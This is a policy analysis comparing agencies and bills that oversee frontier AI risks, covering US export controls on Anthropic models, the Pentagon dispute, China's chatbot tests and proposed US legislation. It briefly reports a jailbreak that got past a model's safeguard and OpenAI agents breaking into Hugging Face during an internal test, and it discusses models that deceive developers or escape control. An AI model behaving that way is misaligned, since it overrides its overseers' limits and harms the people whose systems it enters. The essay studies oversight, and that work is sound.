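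Officials had a different account. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that officials worried about China getting access to the model. If that was the main worry, an export control makes more sense. But the letter did not restrict Americans, and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

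The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were pressing Commerce to help reopen access. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing his export bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day.

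By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to The Free Press Journal. When Anthropic restored the model, it acknowledged that the filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Its finding about the old safeguards makes the original order harder to justify, although a strong safeguard can still have a flaw.

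The order supports the hypothesis in one respect, because an export bureau wrote an export rule, focused on nationality, for a problem that was mostly about a faulty safeguard. But officials tried persuasion first. IAPP, citing Politico, reports that one of them called export controls "a last resort". Commerce also does not seem to have been the main force behind the decision. Once the White House wanted the model offline, it could look in any department for a power to use, and few American laws let an official restrict a commercial model within hours.

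The same month, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Commerce had no need to send it a letter. The agencies and the worry about hacking were the same as in Anthropic's case, but the companies responded differently. An Axios source quoted by The Decoder thought the escalation against Anthropic had less to do with the security risk than with the company's bad relationship with the government, which went back to a dispute with the Pentagon.

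### The Pentagon as a customer

The Department of War had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The company did not think Claude was reliable enough for either.

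This history comes from a federal trial court's ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential, but both are measures a defence ministry can use on a supplier.

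Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. Within days the Treasury, the health department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the nuclear safety regulator, among others, had cut off Claude or forbidden its use. These agencies have very different missions and tools, but they all did the same thing because the president had told them to. This is strong evidence that a presidential order can outweigh any effect of which agency owns a risk.

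Two courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's decision, partly because they applied different laws. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally. It found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them and had denied it a fair process. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The court also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems.

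On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law in that case covers "any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, so it is easier to apply to an American company in a contract dispute than the law in the California case, which is about sabotage by an "adversary". The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also found that a recent dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. However, according to the Northern District of California, Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

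The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

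The Pentagon behaved like a customer that could not get the terms it wanted. A customer can change suppliers, and even the California court accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. But changing suppliers does little about the technical risk the judges discussed. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that one of them, at a hearing in May, described the Pentagon's concern as "The model is unpredictable". In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so if unpredictability is the problem, buying a rival's model would not solve it.

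The law also narrowed the remedy. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but the statute allowed much less, and government lawyers had to keep to it. In court, the Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

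The owner mattered a great deal here, because the Pentagon's interest as a customer led it to treat a developer's safety restriction as the risk. A civilian agency would have had no reason to want Claude for autonomous weapons, so it might have had a different dispute.

### China's tests of what a chatbot says

The Cyberspace Administration of China was policing websites and social media for years before it took on chatbots. Its tests for generative AI follow from that work. A standards committee set out the procedure in February 2024, in a document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard with the same basic approach took effect in November 2025. A developer that wants to offer a chatbot to the public goes through roughly these steps:

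1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It tests refusals with two further sets of at least 500 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.
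4. It sends the results, its question sets and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. Officials there review the file and test the model themselves before the national office decides.

The second set of refusal questions covers subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system. It stops a developer from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

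Eight of the 31 risks concern political and other prohibited content, including subversion, harm to the country's image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongdoing (such as leaking trade secrets), violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine, and none of the 31 concerns loss of control.

The 2024 document also told developers to pay attention to more distant dangers, including AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it set no questions or pass marks for these. At the end of 2025, loss of control and weapons risks still appeared mainly in guidance, such as the safety framework from that September, while the compulsory test measured what a chatbot says.

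A content test could catch a chatbot that gives out a recipe for a toxin, if the testers thought to ask for one, but an agent that deceives its operator could still get a perfect score.

China has the closest match between an agency's old tools and its remedy for AI. The Cyberspace Administration checked posts with keyword lists and sampling, and it now checks chatbot answers the same way. But this is weak evidence that the choice of agency determined the remedy, because the Communist Party's leaders want control over political content whoever enforces it. If they had put the industry ministry in charge of approving chatbots, they would almost certainly have required similar test questions. The choice of agency may matter more for which remedies are missing, because the Cyberspace Administration's staff have less experience with engineering failures than with forbidden words.

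### The Coast Guard and FEMA

Older reorganisations allow a before-and-after comparison. On 1 March 2003 the US Coast Guard moved from the transport department to the new Department of Homeland Security. It had always done a mix of work, including rescuing sailors, enforcing fishing rules, catching drug smugglers and guarding ports. If an agency's owner affects which remedies it pursues, the Coast Guard should have shifted towards security after the move.

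The Coast Guard's mix of work did change, by one measure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, counted the hours that the Coast Guard's ships, boats and aircraft spent on each mission. Its 2004 report, *Relationship between Resources Used and Results Achieved Needs to Be Clearer*, compared the 2003 financial year with the period before the attacks of September 2001. Hours on port and coastal security rose more than twelvefold, while hours on stopping drug smuggling fell by 44% and hours on search and rescue fell by 22%.

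However, the Coast Guard sent its boats to the ports immediately after the attacks, about 18 months before it changed departments, so much of the shift came from the threat. GAO also found that results for the older missions were mostly stable or better despite the lost hours, and that nearly all the programmes it reviewed met their targets. This also counts against the hypothesis, because the change in how the Coast Guard spent its time had no visible effect on what it achieved. It does not show that the hours were useless, since some targets may have been easy and a calm year at sea needs fewer rescues.

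Congress had also protected the Coast Guard in the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. The law kept the Coast Guard intact, barred the department from substantially reducing the service's older missions, and made its head report directly to the secretary. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which joined the department on the same day, had weaker protection. It no longer reported directly to the president, and it lost much of its role in preparing for disasters.

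FEMA's new department, Homeland Security, concentrated on terrorism. Of the 15 disaster scenarios it used for planning, 12 were attacks. GAO reported in July 2005 that almost three-quarters of the department's grant money for local emergency services that year went to programmes explicitly focused on terrorism. A month later Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and killed well over a thousand people along the Gulf Coast, and FEMA's response was widely seen as disastrous.

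The owner looks more important here, because money and planning moved towards the department's main mission, much as Ting's model would predict. But Congress chose most of those grants, and it would probably have spent heavily on counterterrorism after 2001 anyway.

FEMA's longer history also points to leadership. It was an independent agency both when it responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and when its reputation recovered later that decade under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager. Michael Brown, its head during Katrina, had little background in disasters before he joined the agency. In 2006 Congress kept FEMA inside Homeland Security but restored much of its preparedness work, gave it more autonomy and required its head to have relevant experience. FEMA responded much better to Hurricane Sandy in 2012. It failed and recovered under both arrangements, so its place in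 government cannot explain most of the difference in its performance.

### Splitting the promoter from the regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power in the United States and licensed the reactors. Critics thought it was too lax about safety. Congress abolished it in 1974, and from January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled safety while another agency took over research and promotion.

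The split had a limited immediate effect. The NRC inherited the old regulatory staff, rules and methods. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny investigated. It concluded that some of the old philosophy of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC, more than four years after the split.

Some safety and environmental regulation had also begun to tighten before the Atomic Energy Commission was split up. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission was not taking environmental law seriously. The commission had to rewrite its reviews, which held up new licences for about 18 months. The court made it stricter while it was still responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

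The NRC fined the operator of Three Mile Island $155,000, the most it could under a law that capped penalties at $5,000 per violation. In 1980 Congress raised the cap to $100,000, which let the same agency impose fines 20 times as large for each violation.

The separation may still have mattered over a longer period. A regulator with no reactors to promote could recruit different people and build a different reputation. Any such effect is hard to measure because Three Mile Island, rising construction costs and falling demand for new plants changed the industry at the same time.

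Offshore drilling is the most frequently cited case against dual mandates. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within weeks, the interior secretary ordered the agency's break-up. A presidential commission later blamed the regulator's failings partly on the conflict between revenue and safety.

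In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan disputes that explanation. He did find that, in White House ratings of federal programmes in the 2000s, regulators that also did other kinds of work tended to score worse than those that only regulated. But after studying the MMS in detail, he concluded that its structure did not convincingly explain the disaster.

The MMS had kept its revenue and offshore divisions largely apart. They had separate staff in different places, with the revenue division near Denver, and needed little coordination. The agency's most notorious scandal, in which employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry staff, was centred on the revenue side. The offshore staff did favour production, but so did Congress and successive presidents, and a separate safety agency would have answered to the same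 politicians. Much of the public wanted cheaper fuel, and three weeks before the explosion President Obama had proposed opening more of the coast to drilling.

One case study can't show how much each cause mattered, and an agency that did not also sell leases might have found it easier to resist a political push for oil. Carrigan's argument is persuasive mainly because it fits what happened after the break-up began. A shocked government issued major new safety rules in October 2010, a year before it finished separating offshore leasing from safety enforcement.

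Lack of money was a separate problem, since splitting an agency does not by itself add inspectors. The Interior Department's inspector general found in 2010 that the Gulf region had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 production facilities, or roughly one for every 54, while the same agency had one for every five on the Pacific coast.

The new safety bureau also did not quickly become a better investigator. GAO titled its 2016 report *Interior's Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement Restructuring Has Not Addressed Long-Standing Oversight Deficiencies*. The bureau issued stricter rules for controlling wells that year. It was still the owner in 2019, when it loosened some of them under a different president.

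These cases suggest that moving a risk to another agency changes priorities more reliably than it changes results. The table lists other possible explanations for the changes in each case.

| Reorganisation | Evidence that the owner mattered | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard, 2003 | More hours on security, fewer on older missions | The 2001 attacks; the shift began before the move |
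| FEMA, 2003 | Planning and grants focused on terrorism | Congress's spending choices; inexperienced leaders |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1975 | Little in the first four years | Court rulings; Three Mile Island; higher legal penalties |
| Minerals Management Service, 2010–11 | Little improvement in investigations by 2016 | Political support for drilling; too few inspectors |

Moving the AI testing centre from Commerce to the Pentagon would not give it the power to stop a release, because the Pentagon doesn't have that power either.

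### Remedies with no owner

As of December 2026, there are some remedies for misalignment that no agency compared here can provide, whatever its usual approach. The clearest example is a technical standard for alignment, which would be an agreement on what evidence a developer needs before it can reasonably say that a model will follow instructions when nobody is checking.

NIST writes standards, and AISI funds research that such standards would need, but neither can require a developer to follow one. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but it would then have to judge the developer's response without an accepted test.

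When Congress split nuclear regulation from promotion, it gave the NRC its own research office so that it could check safety claims without relying on the industry or on the agency that promoted reactors. An AI equivalent would need researchers with access to models' weights and internal reasoning, a lot of computing power, and legal authority to use what they found. AISI comes closest on research and the AI Office comes closest on legal authority, but neither has both.

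No American agency has a ready tool for dealing with a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. Under the June letter, Anthropic's American employees could keep using Mythos and Fable, because export controls restrict access by foreigners. The Pentagon can stop buying a model, but that doesn't affect one that is not yet for sale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no export to license or product to recall.

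## Which other arrangements have been proposed, and how do they compare?

Several bills in Congress would let an official stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model or using it internally. Most would give this power to the Commerce Department, though lawmakers have also proposed roles for the Energy Department and Homeland Security. None had become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

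### Where the testers could sit

The most modest plan would keep the testing centre in Commerce and make it harder to close. The executive branch created CAISSI, which the bills still call CAISI, on its own authority, so a future administration could close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law. Transformer expects this to offer some protection from political influence and help the centre attract talent. The bill would also require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and become a separate agency within Commerce.

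A related bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the centre track how well AI systems can develop their successors and let it request figures from developers on work completed without human review, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

Even compulsory testing might not give the centre much power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the centre must evaluate frontier models before release but cannot block them. If the centre misses a deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. A staff of about 30 could easily miss deadlines if several companies launched models in the same month.

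A more ambitious plan is to create an independent commission, like the one that regulates nuclear power. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license advanced models. Members of such commissions usually serve fixed terms, which makes it harder for a president to control them. But this protection has weakened. In March 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners before their terms ended.

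A later bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers above a computing threshold to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill covers an unusually wide range of harms, including loss of control, weapons and serious damage to labour markets. The department has the laboratories for much of this work, but it also promotes AI for science, so it would have a dual mandate too.

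Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre to the defence or state department, though Transformer expects no move soon. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would give Homeland Security a narrower job, letting it order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). To use this power well, the department would need good test results, which would probably have to come from another agency.

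The White House has so far preferred to leave agencies where they are and coordinate them through the Super Intelligence Force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could start much sooner this way than under a new law. But Congress has not given the Force power to punish a developer that misses the deadline.

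### The bills in Congress

The table compares the five main bills and drafts as of early December 2026.

| Bill | Owner | Risks covered | Who examines models | Power to block a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Commerce's testing centre | The centre's existing work, mainly cyber and biological | The centre, if developers agree | None | A House committee approved it in June |
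| Great American AI Act | The same centre, moved out of NIST | Catastrophic risks, plus a separate part on the workforce | Licensed private auditors | Auditors' recommendations are not binding | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary in Commerce | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Introduced in July and since revised |
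| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Dangers from advanced models | Private verifiers | Developers need approval before release | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce, including the testing centre | Dangers from frontier models, including automated AI research | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft released on 2 December |

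**The Great American AI Act** is the broadest proposal. Its 269 pages cover frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored it, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Many Democrats disliked its limits on state laws. The Institute for Law & AI said Congress should not pass it in that form, but that a similar bill with narrower limits on states and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

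As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, the **FRONTIER Act** would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would write rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations to verify developers' safety work.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Job losses and most disinformation do not fit this definition.

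The July text gives more weight to misalignment than the June executive order does. A developer would have 72 hours to report a loss of control. It would also have to report a model that deceived the developer to get around controls, if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The largest developers would have to give their verifiers unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Verifiers would report at least every six months and would also cover models used only inside the company.

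Developers would publish their safety frameworks, a report on each new model and redacted copies of the verifiers' assessments. The public could not obtain the full assessments through freedom-of-information requests.

If a model seemed to present an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could restrict its development, release or internal use:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this if there is no time.
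2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing.
3. After a written finding, the secretary may issue a final order for 90 days and must publish it, with redactions if necessary. Each renewal requires a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

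A violation could cost $10 million a day. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, who is the specialist, but could ignore the advice. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would therefore have had trouble using such a risk to justify its June export controls on Anthropic, though it might have cited another reason, such as diversion to China.

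The July text has some clear weaknesses. It applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the under secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would be exempt. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes a criticism that the bill's text supports, since the under secretary's post appears in a list of definitions and the only dedicated money comes from registration fees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

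Developers would also choose and pay their verifiers, who might hesitate to upset a large client. The act tries to counter this by setting conflict-of-interest rules and letting the under secretary revoke licences. The sponsors argued that private verifiers under the earlier draft would be more agile than a federal regulator, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

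Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, but it still lacks binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also relies on private verifiers. Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The main difference from FRONTIER is that a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The government would not have to prove an imminent danger to block a release, but a slow regulator could hold up a harmless model.

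**The SAFE AI Act** is the most far-reaching proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, internal or external. Models would have to meet government safety standards, so it would be obvious who is responsible for the missing technical standard for alignment. The testing centre could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

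Celeste Maloy, the draft's one Republican backer, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. The centre would need part of that time anyway, because it does not have enough staff to put evaluators inside every large developer.

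Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill, under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale described in the FRONTIER Act, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic calls the proposals sensible. It has an obvious interest in limiting sudden orders, having lost two models to one in June, but clear limits could also protect its competitors and customers from arbitrary decisions.

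### An outside check on the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the June framework but change who checks the work. Its main criticism is that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is badly designed, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to notice.

One proposal is for the defence department to designate federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Suitable candidates include MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, or specialised parts of them. These centres work mostly for the government, do not rely on money from AI developers, and already have secure facilities and technical staff. Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, much as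 agencies do when they approve a cloud service after an outside security assessment.

The federation also wants public criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. NIST would write the criteria after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA, and would base them on what an organisation does. A company that runs a power grid could then see why it had or hadn't qualified, without learning anything about the classified test.

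The federation admits that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts. Time could be the bigger problem, since the government gets at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners do. The assessors could avoid much of the delay by reviewing the benchmark in advance and then checking only a sample of the individual results.

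The centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the Pentagon, which sponsors many of them and includes the NSA. They could still catch technical errors but might be reluctant to challenge such a powerful customer. The proposal also leaves the test focused on cyber skills.

### Plans in Britain and the EU

British ministers have considered giving AISI a basis in law. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said the government would legislate to make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. He left the post in September 2025 without introducing a bill. When the new government broke up DSIT, AISI's parent department, in July 2026, it moved the institute to the Cabinet Office instead of making it independent. The cyber security bill that ministers were considering in October might cover loss of control.

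An arm's-length AISI would be harder for a prime minister to silence, and a law could give it the right to see models before release. But it might lose the direct route to the prime minister that it used in November, and some of its influence as a result. Developers might also share less with a body that could force them to cooperate.

In March 2025, Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a bill in the House of Lords to create an AI Authority. The authority would look for gaps between existing regulators and help them take a consistent approach. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

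In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving the EU's AI Office a larger role. Under the AI Act as first passed, the office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with them. The proposal would make the office responsible for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines.

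If a social network had its own chatbot, for example, the Commission would supervise both the chatbot and the platform's handling of disinformation. This would bring oversight of two of the four risks closer together, but it would also add work for an office already short of testers.

### One owner or several?

A single agency in charge of AI risks would be easier to hold responsible, and companies would deal with only one set of rules. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, argues that governments should usually try better coordination before merging agencies. Overlapping responsibilities are common in American government, partly because different committees of Congress write different laws. A merger can cost a lot and disrupt specialised work, and the old offices still have to coordinate inside the new department.

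When agencies' responsibilities overlap, Congress can require one agency to consult another, the agencies can sign agreements on who does what, and the White House can coordinate them. Agencies can also write rules together. In 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates greenhouse gases from cars, and the transport department, which regulates fuel economy, issued matching standards so that carmakers could design one fleet that met both.

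For the June order, this approach might require the NSA to consult Commerce about the threshold and explain in writing why it rejected any advice. That would be much easier than moving the testing centre. But coordination takes staff time, and a weak agency may find it hard to influence a strong one. Coordination also works best when each agency already has useful powers. An agreement between the NSA and Commerce will not let them stop a release if neither already has the power to do so.

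Another argument for having several owners is that two testers might catch a flaw that one would miss. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), Ting, whose model of task assignment appeared earlier, finds that duplication can help when agencies do not share the politicians' goals. If at least one agency does share them, a second may be less useful or even harmful, because each agency can leave the hard work to the other.

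A simplified example, which is not Ting's own model, shows how this can happen. An agency chooses its probability φ of catching a dangerous flaw, at a cost of φ². It values a catch at *w*, whichever agency makes it. Working alone, it chooses φ = *w*/2. If a second, identical agency tests the model independently, each agency's effort matters only when the other misses the flaw. The benefit of a little more effort falls to *w*(1 − φ), while its cost is still 2φ, so each agency chooses φ = *w*/(2 + *w*).

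| Value the agency puts on a catch (*w*) | One agency's chance of catching the flaw | Chance for each of two agencies | Chance that at least one of the two catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 9% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 33% | 56% |
| 1.6 | 80% | 44% | 69% |

Two agencies do much better than one if they are indifferent, but worse if they are dedicated. In practice, agencies may work harder because they want credit for finding a flaw first, which would reduce the free-riding. They may also use similar tests and miss the same flaws, which would make duplication less valuable than in the table.

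Congress would have more reason to want a second agency to test for misalignment if the first focused mainly on hacking. The two agencies could also avoid free-riding by dividing the work, with the NSA testing cyber skills and a civilian centre testing whether models follow instructions.

Enforcement can have several owners too. Under the July FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue developers. If the federal government then sued over the same violation, the state's case would pause. The states would mainly be a backup in case federal officials did nothing.

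### Comparing the designs

The table rates six designs, assuming that Congress or the White House adopted each roughly as its backers describe it.

| Design | Independence | Expertise | Openness | Access to models | Which of the four risks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger testing centre in Commerce | Low; the White House can overrule it | Good at testing, but a small staff | Used to publishing, when allowed | Voluntary | Biological misuse; possibly misalignment |
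| New regulator in Commerce | Limited; it answers to the Commerce Secretary | Must hire or license many testers | FRONTIER would require redacted reports | Compulsory | Misalignment and biological misuse |
| Independent commission | High, if fixed terms protect its members | Must recruit most of its staff | Usually publishes rules and decisions | Compulsory, if Congress says so | Depends on the law |
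| Energy Department | Mixed; it also promotes AI for science | Strong on weapons and computing | Much of its work is classified | Compulsory under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Misalignment, weapons and labour disruption |
| NSA-led testing with outside assessors | Independent of developers, but it also uses their models | Strongest on cyber | Public criteria for partners, classified tests | Voluntary | None directly; cyber skill is a partial guide to loss of control |
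| Several owners with a White House coordinator | Low; the president controls it | Can draw on every agency | Depends on the president | Mostly voluntary | Could cover all four |

A more independent body can have less influence. A commission could publish a finding that embarrassed the president, but a White House coordinator could get several agencies to act on the same finding within hours. Expertise can also conflict with openness, because some of the best weapons specialists work where most results are secret.

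Compulsory access is stronger than voluntary access but takes longer to arrange. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the spring of 2027, most of it would not apply until late 2028, and agencies would have to rely on voluntary testing until then.

The new regulators in Commerce would look for sudden disasters, so they would probably miss a gradual loss of entry-level jobs or a steady increase in fake political videos. A coordinator would cover more risks because it could ask the Labor Department and the FTC about both, but neither agency has tools for testing whether a model will escape its developer's control.
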